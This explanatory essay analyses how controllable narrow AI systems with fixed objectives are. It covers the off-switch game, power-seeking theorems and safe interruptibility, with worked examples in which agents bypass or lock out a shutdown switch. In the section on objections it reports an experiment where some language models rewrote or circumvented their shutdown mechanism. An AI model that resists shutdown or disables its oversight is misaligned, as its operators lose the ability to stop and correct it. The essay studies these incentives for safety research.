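# The Controllability of Narrow AI Systems with Fixed Objectives

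## What is a narrow system with a fixed objective, and what does controlling one involve?

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system does one task or a small family of related tasks, such as playing a board game, setting prices or spotting faults in machinery. General models, such as the language models behind chatbots, learn from broad data and can attempt almost any task a person can put into words. Narrow systems have been superhuman (better than the best people) at some tasks for decades, but they can still make mistakes.

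The operator is the person or organisation that runs such a system and is responsible for controlling it. Controllability is the degree to which the operator can stop, correct, redirect, limit and predict what the system does. A Go program's skill seems to pose no threat to this control, because the program can only play Go. Whether the same is true of other narrow systems depends on the actions they can take, the objectives they pursue and the environments they run in.

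### Three narrow systems

AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, plays Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. It observes the position on the board, its actions are the legal moves, and its reward at the end of the game is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it only the rules and had it play against itself, starting from random moves. Within 24 hours it was superhuman at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, so each trained program is narrow even though the learning method is general.

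The pricing algorithm comes from economics. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two competing firms that each use a learning program to set their price. In every period, the program observes the prices both firms charged in the previous period, picks a price between a fixed minimum and maximum, and receives its own firm's profit as the reward. Frick gave the programs no way to communicate and no knowledge of the market.

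The plasma controller runs part of a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine a plasma (a hot, electrically charged gas) for research on nuclear fusion. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network in a simulator and then ran it on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. Ten thousand times a second, the network reads 34 loops that measure magnetic flux, 38 magnetic field probes and the currents in 19 coils, along with targets for the plasma's shape and current, and sets a voltage for each coil. At each step in training, it received a reward between 0 and 1 that was higher the closer the plasma came to its targets, with a large penalty for reaching a forbidden condition.

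A system's environment is everything that its actions can affect and that its observations come from. A board game is a closed environment because its rules are known, anyone can reset it, and the operator is not part of it. A real market is an open environment, with changing rules, lasting consequences and other actors. Frick's simulated market is closed, though it represents an open one. The tokamak is somewhere in between. Its physics is well understood, but Degrave and colleagues knew of conditions that their simulator represented poorly, and a bad action on the actual machine has real effects.

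### Choosing actions for a score

All three systems fit, more or less closely, a mathematical description called a Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states that the environment can be in;
- a set of actions, the action space;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function r(s, a), the numerical score for each step;
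- a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected total r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …

For example, a heater might control a room that is either cold or warm. If the heater runs this minute, the room is warm in the next one; otherwise it is cold. A warm minute adds 1 point and running the heater subtracts 0.4. Starting from a cold room, the policy "always off" earns nothing. "Always on" loses 0.4 in the first minute and gains 0.6 in every later minute. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total is −0.4 + 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5, and the best policy heats the room. With a discount factor of 0.3, the total is about −0.14, and the best policy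 leaves the room cold for ever. The behaviour reverses even though the room and the heater are the same, because the discount factor, which an occupant would never see, is different.

Degrave and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its value. Frick avoided discounting and had the algorithms maximise average profit, because a factor of 0.99 per half-hour would make next year's profits count for almost nothing. The market also fits the definition less neatly because each program's environment contains a rival that is learning, so the transition probabilities shift as the rival's policy changes.

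### What makes an objective fixed

An objective is fixed if the designers set it in advance and the system treats it as final, so nothing people say or do while the system runs counts as evidence that the objective is wrong. If the occupants of the heated room go on holiday, the reward function still gives a point for every warm minute, so the best policy heats an empty room. This is a specification error, a difference between the objective as written and what the designers intended. If the heater could warm the thermometer without warming the room, it would score well without doing what the score was meant to reward, which researchers call reward hacking. A system without a fixed objective could treat a complaint, or someone reaching for the switch, as information about what to aim for.

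A system with a fixed objective can still be flexible. AlphaZero's play went from random to superhuman while its scoring rule stayed the same. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained one controller in a simulation of the EAST tokamak. It takes its targets as inputs, so an operator can request a different plasma without retraining. The rule for scoring closeness to the targets stays the same whatever targets the operator chooses. Each part of the score has the form 1/(1 + (d/γ)²), where d is the distance from the target and γ is the error at which that part is worth one half. They combined the parts so that the worst one dominates, because a plain weighted sum would let the controller neglect one target to do better on another.

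The finished system may also not contain the reward function. Degrave and colleagues used the reward function only in the simulator and put just the policy network on the tokamak. Changing the reward function meant training a new policy, which generally took one to three days.

### Five abilities

Stopping a system, or interrupting it, means overriding the action it has chosen, up to and including shutdown. Correcting it means repairing an error in the objective or the policy so that the system does what its designers originally intended. Redirecting it means giving it a new goal. Limiting it means keeping its actions within bounds. An operator can do this by narrowing the action space or by adding a shield. A shield is a separate component that blocks or replaces any action that would break a stated safety rule, like a cut-out that turns the heater off at 30 degrees. Foreseeing means knowing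 beforehand what the system will do.

A system can be controllable in some ways but not in others. The operator of AlphaZero can end a game at any time, and the rules confine the program to legal moves. But no instruction will make the trained Go network play chess, and an operator who plays worse than the program can expect it to win but can't predict how.

Even stopping the plasma controller takes some work. Degrave and colleagues ended one demonstration by having the controller return the plasma to its starting condition and lower the current to shut down safely. They could not redirect the controller during a run because they had compiled the table of targets into the program beforehand, though they noted that a later version could easily accept targets live.

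Some limits hold more firmly than others. On TCV, the designers trained the controller to stay within some operational limits, such as the maximum coil current, by ending a simulated run with a penalty whenever it broke one. These limits hold only as far as the training carries over to the real machine. Adishchev and colleagues built the capacity of the power supply into the action space, so the network cannot command a coil current above the rated 12.5 kiloamperes. A firm limit can still be set in the wrong place. Frick confined prices to a range from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, which included every price that would worry a competition authority.

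Foreseeing is the hardest of the five to define, because an operator may be able to predict the result but not the behaviour, or the average but not the single case. When Degrave and colleagues specified only a certain position and current, their system produced a plasma with little vertical stretch, a shape they hadn't requested but which removes a known instability. The designers welcomed this solution, but the same freedom could have produced a bad one. Adishchev and colleagues got further with prediction by testing their controller on 1,024 sampled scenarios. It brought the plasma into the desired configuration, clear of the wall, in at least 98% of runs with target currents below 300 kiloamperes and in 59% of runs above that. An operator with those figures knows roughly when to trust the controller, even without knowing any coil command in advance. Frick's results were harder to predict,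 since a hundred runs that differed only in their random seeds ended with profits anywhere between 10% and 60% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

None of the five abilities guarantees a good outcome for anyone else. A firm that wants monopoly prices could have complete control of its pricing algorithm, and its customers would pay more as a result. Operators with decent intentions can also give bad orders.

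### When the machine obeys

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) illustrates bad orders and four types of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and takes the passenger to the gym because it has judged that a workout would do them good.

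Yampolskiy places narrow assistants such as Siri under explicit control. The other arrangements give the machine progressively more of the decision, until the passenger decides nothing. He concludes that neither extreme offers both control and safety, since people in charge can give contradictory or malevolent orders, and an AI in charge leaves people without control. This dilemma is most serious for a machine that can model what its passenger wants. A heater or a Go program has no such model, so aligned and delegated control are impossible for it. Implicit control is possible if designers plan a safe way to stop in advance, much as the TCV team planned its ramp-down.

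Yampolskiy also divides the control problem by type of system: narrow AI, artificial general intelligence (which would match people across most tasks), superintelligence, and AI that repeatedly improves itself. He splits narrow AI into static systems and systems that keep learning, and says that deterministic systems, which always respond to the same input in the same way, are much easier to control than others. His example of a system that is easy to control is a static program that plays tic-tac-toe. People can verify its source code, and he calls it "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe".

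The claim is convincing for tic-tac-toe, which is controllable largely because it is small. There are fewer than 20,000 ways to fill nine squares with noughts, crosses and blanks, so a person with a computer can check the program's reply to every one. Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), so no such check is possible. Being static and deterministic does not by itself show that a system is controllable. The plasma controller was both once it reached the tokamak, because its designers had frozen the network and removed the randomness used in training, but they still had to run it to learn much of what it would do.

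Yampolskiy leaves the easy and average cases for future work and addresses the worst one, self-improving superintelligence, reasoning that a solution there would also cover simpler systems. But neither his argument that nobody can control a superintelligence nor the example of the tic-tac-toe program settles whether anyone can control a pricing algorithm. The wide range of systems between these extremes, which he set aside, is especially important to his later argument for building only narrow AI.

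### Control over what happens

Control can also be judged by whether people achieve their goals, regardless of what the machine obeys. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway. It lists four requirements. The person or group must be able to set goals and set them again when circumstances change. The system they use must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It must also have "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for enough capacity to counter whatever disturbances arise in the environment. Finally, the goals of the system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goal of the whole.

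Chin and colleagues' running example is a thermostat that should hold an office within two degrees of 20°C. In a blizzard the heating may be too weak, which is a lack of variety. Variety is also lacking if the thermostat reads the temperature only once a year, or if somebody has configured strong heating never to run at full power. In each case the operator might have all five abilities over the device (to stop, correct, redirect, limit and foresee it) and still have a cold office. Conversely, a delivery company does not decide how its drivers steer, yet it controls its deliveries as long as the parcels arrive. If a driver steals the load, the driver is in control instead of the company. Chin and colleagues therefore hold that control is always relative to who has it and at what level of goal.

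By Chin and colleagues' definition, people can lose control to systems far below superintelligence, even if no AI gains control. For example, police forces that relied on inaccurate facial recognition made wrongful arrests, though the software was not seeking control. This conclusion depends partly on how broad the definition is, since it also counts a broken thermostat as a loss of control. Chin and colleagues accept that such losses often do no harm. They also leave the meanings of "plausibly" and "reliably" to be decided in each context, so the definition alone is not enough to establish that a given system is controllable.

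One danger is peculiar to fixed objectives. An organisation may buy an expensive AI system that works well towards certain goals. If the organisation's goals later change, it may be unable to change the system's goals easily, or replacing the system may cost too much. The organisation has then lost the ability to re-set the system's goals, the first item on Chin and colleagues' list, even though nothing has malfunctioned and the off switch may work perfectly.

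## Does a fixed objective give a system a reason to resist being switched off?

Nobody programs a Go program or a plasma controller to protect itself, but a fixed objective can still give a machine a reason to resist being switched off. Some researchers argue that a machine won't resist shutdown unless somebody builds in a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replies that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If disabling the off switch raises the score that a machine maximises, then disabling it is part of the machine's best policy, whether or not the machine fears being off.

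The remaining question is when disabling the switch does raise the score. Researchers have studied this using a simple game between a human and a robot, and a theorem about what most objectives have in common.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to one decision by a robot and one by a human. (Russell was among the authors.) There is a single action that the robot could carry out, and it is worth some amount U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

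- It can act at once, bypassing the human. Disabling the switch is one way to do this.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or presses the switch, which is again worth 0.

The robot and the human receive the same payoff, so the game has no built-in conflict of interest. Suppose the action's value to the human, U, is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human is rational, meaning she presses the switch exactly when the action would harm her.

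| Robot's move | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, which is the expected loss that the human's veto prevents (0.4 × 10). In general the advantage of waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0},

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead and E stands for the average over the robot's probabilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. The reason is familiar from decision theory: a free answer from someone who knows the truth can't make a decision worse.

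If the robot is certain that U is +10, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10p, where p is the probability that the human lets a good action go ahead. Waiting therefore never beats acting, and equals it only when the human never errs. If the human wrongly presses the switch one time in ten, waiting is worth 9, so the robot's best move is to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, for a robot with this kind of certainty, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

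That exception offers an operator little reassurance, because the robot evaluates the human's choices by the objective as written. Suppose the designers' formula gives the action +10 when its true value is −10. A human who presses the switch is right, but by the formula she has lost 10 points. If the robot's model of her predicts that she will press the switch, the robot will treat her as error-prone, and bypassing her will score higher. The operator needs the switch in case the objective is misspecified, but that same error removes the robot's reason to leave the switch alone.

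Uncertainty about the objective doesn't help unless the robot also treats the human's choice as evidence about the action's value. If the robot models a press of the switch as a random event that happens with probability q whatever the action is worth, waiting is worth 2 × (1 − q), which is less than the 2 points it expects from acting. It then behaves as if it had a fixed objective that gave the action +2. More generally, in any Markov decision process, a system that can't learn more about the reward function has the same best policy whether it has a spread of possible reward functions or just their average.

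### Russell's case against fixed objectives

The game supports Russell's broader argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). People can't write down everything they care about, so a written objective will leave something out, and a system with a fixed objective won't learn of the gap from people's reactions. The better the system gets at its task, the more its own policy outscores whatever people would have it do instead, as measured by the written objective. Russell proposes designing machines on three principles, restated in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025): the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

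Making a robot less certain about what people want can make it defer to them more, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who makes a robot for customers whose tastes vary. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty about those tastes matches the evidence. If the designer makes it less certain than the evidence warrants, it defers more but achieves less, and the loss grows with the number of possible actions. The researchers also argue that not every machine should defer to whoever is present. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give its passenger an off switch.

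Deference also shrinks as the robot learns. For a robot whose probabilities form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², facing a human who sometimes errs, they derive

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how steeply the human's approval rises with the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, but the more strongly the robot expects the action to be good or bad, the more it expects to lose if she overrules it. As the uncertainty σ² falls towards zero, so does the benefit of waiting that could outweigh the human's mistakes. If the robot can learn what the human wants without her, it may do best to disable the switch, collect the information and then decide for itself, a possibility that the paper leaves for later work.

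How far Russell's argument applies to narrow systems depends on its first premise, that the written objective leaves something out. In Go, the objective leaves out nothing that matters within the game, because the designers wanted a program that wins and rewarded it for winning. Making such a program unsure whether winning is good would only make it play worse. In Frick's simulated market, the reward is profit, which the firm wants, but it leaves out other things that the law requires of the firm and that customers want from it. The premise is strongest where a measurable score stands in for a broader goal.

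### How reliable does the human have to be?

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) removed the bell curve and the particular model of human error. The human has only two options, so any irrationality amounts to some probability of picking the worse one, and this probability may differ between good and bad actions. They showed that waiting beats acting when the expected loss the human prevents by stopping bad actions exceeds the expected gain she forfeits by stopping good ones.

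In the example, a human who is right with probability p prevents a loss of 4p and forfeits a gain of 6 × (1 − p), so the robot does better by waiting for her if p is above 0.6. Which errors she makes matters as much as how many. A nervous supervisor who stops every bad action and half of the good ones prevents a loss of 4 and forfeits a gain of 3, so the robot should still wait for her. If a supervisor approves everything, waiting for her is worth the same as acting, because she never changes the outcome.

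When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the human must be right more often than the action is good. If further evidence raises the robot's probability of a good outcome from 0.6 to 0.95, she must be right more than 95% of the time. This is a problem for superhuman systems, whose operators are by definition worse judges of the task. Any advantage the operator has is in knowing what the task is for. A system that is uncertain only about which action will work has no reason to consult someone who knows less about that than it does.

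Even a perfectly rational human may not be worth waiting for if she can't see what the machine sees. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an assistant that has obtained some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows only whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following amounts to both of them:

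| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide from her version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so she agrees. The expected value of always waiting is 1. A better plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to wait only when the code is modern. The user then knows that the code is modern whenever she is asked, and she refuses on version 1.0, where it would crash her computer. This plan has an expected value of 7/4, the highest of any plan. So the assistant sometimes bypasses the switch even though it shares the user's interests and neither of them makes mistakes.

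Always waiting is among the best plans if the user knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can tell her all of it. Between those extremes, the obvious repairs of giving the user more information or letting the assistant tell her more can make the assistant wait less. Garber and colleagues construct an example with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the user can see only the first digit, the assistant always waits and the pair earn 1 on average. When she can see the full number, their best plan earns 4/3, and the assistant runs one type of code without asking. Letting the assistant send one extra message can also change a policy of always waiting into one of almost never waiting.

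This behavior could still be harmful even though, by construction, it gives the user the highest payoff available. Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff in such a model may not capture everything the human cares about. Operators of fast narrow systems normally have less information than the system does. For example, no operator could take in all of the plasma controller's sensor readings before the next voltage is due.

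### What the 2025 work adds

In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, the robot first learns what the human wants from a set of her choices, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer to her. They find that, as in the original game, deferring is never optimal if the human sometimes errs and the robot is certain of her preferences. They ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 error-prone choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her preferences, as a standard neural network does, never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty did, even when they computed it only approximately.

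They then drop the assumption that asking takes no time or effort. If a robot is certain that acting is worth +10, and asking subtracts 1, then waiting for a perfectly rational human is worth only 9. The uncertain robot in the first table would accept a loss of up to 4 to get the human's answer. A fixed objective therefore gives a robot no reason to consult even a perfectly rational human once doing so takes any time or effort.

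Another of their results concerns people with more than one aim. An employee who handles refunds may care about both the cost to the shop and its returns policy, and sometimes neither option is better on both counts. Her preferences are then incomplete, meaning that she neither ranks the options nor is indifferent between them. If forced to choose, she may choose differently on different days. A robot that assumes a single ranking interprets this as error, and a robot without uncertainty will then bypass her although she is fully rational. Letting her answer that the options are incomparable restores the original result. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually train language models on forced choices like these.

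They concede that the findings of Garber and colleagues undermine their own guarantees too, because a human and a machine with the same preferences can make different decisions if they hold different beliefs about the world.

Instead of relying on uncertainty, designers could make a system obey by writing the off switch into its objective. A constant bonus for being off would lead the system to shut itself down, and a constant bonus for being on would lead it to block the switch, so the bonus has to go to whichever state the human has asked for. But if obeying earns 100 points and each finished task earns 10, the system scores higher by ignoring a shutdown command whenever more than ten tasks remain. An infinite bonus would avoid that problem, but it would give every obedient plan the same infinite score, so the score wouldn't distinguish good work from bad.

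Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic ordering, in which the system first compares two plans by whether they obey the shutdown instruction and uses the task score only to break ties. No number of finished tasks can then outweigh one act of disobedience, which is what "non-Archimedean" means in their title. They think the approach suits shutdown better than most rules, because "shut down when told" is fairly clear, whereas a strict ban on killing might stop a robot from driving at all. The machine's surroundings still have to cope when it stops, as an airliner does by having a pilot on board when the autopilot disengages.

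A rule of this kind can be part of a fixed objective and still give the system no reason to disobey. So a fixed objective produces resistance only when it leaves out the switch or gives it only finite weight. The proposal is still theoretical, and in the model the robot chooses after the human's instruction has arrived. A system that acts over time might have reason to influence whether anyone presses the button later, a possibility the authors mention but don't analyse.

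### Why most objectives favour staying on

The off-switch game starts from a given objective. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead hold the environment fixed and ask what the best policies for many different objectives have in common. They define the power of a state as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there. In the notation of Markov decision processes, with δ for the discount factor,

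POWER(s, δ) = ((1 − δ)/δ) × E[V*(s, δ) − R(s)].

V*(s, δ) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the system cannot influence it. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step. E averages over a range of reward functions, so a state has high power if a system that starts there can do well whatever it is supposed to maximise.

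A building with three rooms that a system can enter but never leave shows how the formula works. From the entrance, the left door opens onto a corridor that leads only to a room called Off. The right door opens onto a corridor that leads to rooms B and C. Every state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The reward for Off is 1/2 on average, so the left corridor's power is 1/2. From the right corridor, the system can pick the better of two rooms. The larger of two such rewards is 2/3 on average, so the right corridor's power is 2/3.

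The theorem depends on a symmetry in this layout. The right side contains a copy of the left side (a corridor and one room) and an extra room. Suppose going left is strictly best under some reward function, and we swap the rewards of the two corridors and the rewards of Off and B. Going right then offers everything that going left offered before, so it is strictly better than going left. The swap therefore matches every objective that favours Off with one that favours the right side, and no two objectives have the same match. Because of the extra room, some objectives that favour the right side are not matched with any that favour Off.

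Turner and colleagues also speak of "most" reward functions in this sense. They take one reward function and list every version made by shuffling its rewards among the states, counting each version once. "Most" means that, whichever reward function they start from, at least as many versions favor the side with more options as favor the other side. If only the final room counts and the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them. Two put the 10 on Off, and four put it on B or C.

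For most reward functions, the best policy for a system that maximises average reward over an unlimited future never enters an Off state, provided that the system cannot leave Off and could settle in other states instead. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour escaping a nearby ghost, including ones unrelated to the game's score. Turner and colleagues conclude that systems of this kind would generally prevent people from deactivating them "if physically possible".

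Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, strengthened the result in two ways. First, they quantified "most". If the larger set of options contains n separate copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Adding a fourth room, D, to the right side of the building makes n equal to 3, so at least three-quarters of the versions favour staying on, leaving ties aside. Second, they showed that the result also holds for systems that aren't optimal, as long as the method that produces their behaviour is retargetable, meaning that changing the reward can redirect it from one outcome to another.

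Because the theory relies on retargetability, whether it applies to a system depends on how competent the system is. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game with very sparse rewards, a 2015 learning method called DQN never got out of the first room. No choice of reward could make it prefer the other rooms, because it never discovered them. A system that explores better can be steered to those rooms by changing its reward, so the tendency applies to it. By the same reasoning, Turner and Tadepalli attribute the harmlessness of the learning systems of their day to what those systems could not learn, and they expect the tendency to appear as training methods improve.

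### The Go program

A Go program seems like an ideal candidate to resist being switched off, because it has a fixed objective, has no uncertainty about that objective, and makes better decisions than the people around it. If it could wait for a human to approve each move, its best policy in the off-switch game would be never to wait.

The program can't represent its own shutdown or act to prevent it. No position on the board represents an operator, a power cable or a program that has stopped running, and no legal move affects any of them. Wängberg and colleagues list this as one of the known routes to a system that accepts shutdown. They call it ignorance, because a system that can't learn about the possibility of shutdown won't resist it.

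The power-seeking theorem applies to Go, but the options it concerns are moves and positions. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. After the opponent passes, passing leads to one final position, while playing on keeps many within reach. Against an opponent with a fixed way of playing, most ways of scoring final positions would therefore favour playing on. Under the real scoring rule, a player who is ahead can pass and win. The theorem is correct about most reward functions, but it does not establish what is best under this one, which the designers chose and anyone can examine directly.

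Turner and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Counting every shuffled version equally makes sense for someone who knows nothing about the objective, but designers try to specify good objectives. They argue that it may still be hard to find a version that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. That is a reasonable worry about a system that acts in the world at large, but it has little force for a board game, where the only power available is over the board.

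### Objections to the argument from power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent doesn't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach its goals. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. An argument that AI threatens human extinction or permanent disempowerment must also show that many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorem of Turner and colleagues shows this.

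One informal argument starts from the difficulty of giving machines the right goals. Thorstad replies that small errors in those goals don't matter much. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would have a wrong goal but do no great harm. For large errors, he considers Russell's example of a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone alive tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad put the case to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He infers that advanced systems needn't receive their goals as crude formulas, and that their grasp of morality makes such gross misreadings unlikely.

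This reassurance doesn't extend to systems with fixed objectives. Thorstad grants that rewards could be dramatically wrong if designers had to formalise them and code them in, which is how designers produce a narrow system's reward function. Such a system also lacks the kind of reservations that stop Thorstad in the bank example. In a pricing program that maximises profit, nothing counts against profit unless someone included it in the reward. If a profitable action is available and training finds it, the program will probably take it.

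Thorstad's criticism concerns the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and the evidence for that can be weak even when the evidence for smaller failures is strong. An operator who can't turn off one trading program has lost control of it, whether or not anything worse follows. A model's answer to a moral question is also limited evidence of what it will do. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models were warned that they would be shut down partway through a series of tasks. Some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes rewrote or circumvented the shutdown mechanism and carried on with the tasks.

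Thorstad's demand for a specific argument is the part of the objection that survives. Neither a general tendency among reward functions nor a story about superintelligence shows that a particular system will resist its operator. With a narrow system, researchers can often examine the actual objective and environment instead.

### When resistance pays

In the heater example from the previous section, a warm minute earns 1 point, a minute of heating loses 0.4, and always heating is worth 5 at a discount factor of 0.9. Now suppose an occupant will switch the heater off for good after the first minute. The heater can prevent this by locking the controls, which loses 1 point. If it doesn't lock them, it loses 0.4 in the first minute, gets one warm minute and then stops, for a total of −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5. If it does, the total is 5 − 1 = 4. The best policy is therefore to lock the controls, even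 though the reward function counts only warmth and the points lost to heating and locking.

The result depends on three features of the set-up. The first condition is that the system's model must include the switch, or training must expose the system to shutdown often enough for its policy to reflect it. Whether interruptions during training do this depends on the learning method. If the heater's model leaves out the occupant, for example, always heating is worth 5 without the lock and 4 with it, so the heater leaves the controls alone. The language models in the shutdown experiment met the first condition directly, because the warning was in the text they received.

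If we now remove the lock but keep the occupant in the model, the heater's best total falls to 0.5, and the heater can do nothing about it. An incentive to stay on has no effect unless some available action, or sequence of actions, changes the chance of shutdown. What designers put in the action space therefore matters a great deal, though how firmly such limits hold is a separate question.

Finally, a short enough horizon removes the heater's reason to use the lock. With a discount factor of 0.6, heating for one minute is still worthwhile, but the later minutes that the lock would protect are worth less than the reward lost by using it, so the heater runs and lets the occupant switch it off. Using the lock becomes worthwhile at a discount factor of about 0.74. The plasma controller has a discount factor of 0.99, but each step lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, so rewards more than a few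 hundredths of a second away hardly count. Frick's pricing programs don't discount at all, which is the case covered by Turner and colleagues' shutdown result. They meet the condition on the horizon but fail the other two, because they can observe and set only prices.

The plasma controller did learn to avoid the penalised stop that followed a broken operating limit in the simulator. It learned this because its coil voltages could prevent the stop and the penalty came soon enough to affect what it learned. The simulation did not include the operator's off switch, and no coil voltage could have disabled that switch.

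## Does a system that learns under supervision learn to avoid interruption?

A system can learn to avoid interruption even when its reward function is right and nobody meant the interruptions to teach it anything. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1 because carrying matters more to the owner. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot gets no reward for the trip. A trip outside therefore yields 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

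The robot can learn this without a model of the person or the switch, because the shutdowns affect the rewards it learns from. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from its training data to prevent this is likely to introduce another bias. For example, if people interrupt exactly the trips that are about to go wrong, the remaining data will contain no trips that go wrong.

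### Interruption as a change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as something that happens to the robot's policy instead of something that happens in its environment. When the operator gives the signal, the robot temporarily switches to an interruption policy, such as "go back inside" or "stop moving". The training data then look as if the robot had chosen those actions itself. In symbols, the robot's behaviour is

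θ × I(h) × π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ × I(h)) × π(a | h),

which gives the probability of action a after the history h. Here π is the policy that the robot is learning, π_INT is the interruption policy, and I(h) is the probability that the history, including any signal from the operator, triggers an interruption. The number θ puts a cap on that probability. If θ is 0.9, the robot ignores one press of the button in ten.

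A policy is safely interruptible if θ, the probability that the robot obeys an interruption, can rise to 1 on some schedule while the learned policy becomes as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. This must hold whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever the robot does during them. In the limit, the robot obeys every interruption and otherwise acts as if there would never be another.

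Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to show that the policy that earns the most reward under interruption can fail this test. In state 1, action A earns 1 and leads to state 2, while action B earns 0.9 and leaves the system in state 1. In state 2, action A also earns 1, but with probability θ the operator interrupts and imposes action B, which earns 0. The discount factor is 0.5.

Without interruptions, always taking A is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying in state 1 by taking B is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, A is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75, where 1 is the first reward, 0.5 × 0.5 is the discounted value of an even chance of the next one, and the final 0.5 is the most that all later steps could add. A system that maximises the reward it actually collects will therefore always choose B and never enter the state where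 the operator interrupts, while a safely interruptible system will choose A and earn less.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total reward from taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. Suppose the action earns r and leads to state s′. The algorithms then update the entry as follows, where α is the learning rate and δ the discount factor:

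| Algorithm | New value of Q(s, a) |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + δ × (highest Q in state s′)] |
| Sarsa | (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + δ × Q(s′, a′)] |

The Q-learning and Sarsa updates differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the best entry for the next state, whatever action the system takes there. Sarsa uses the entry for a′, the action the system actually takes next, even if the operator imposed it.

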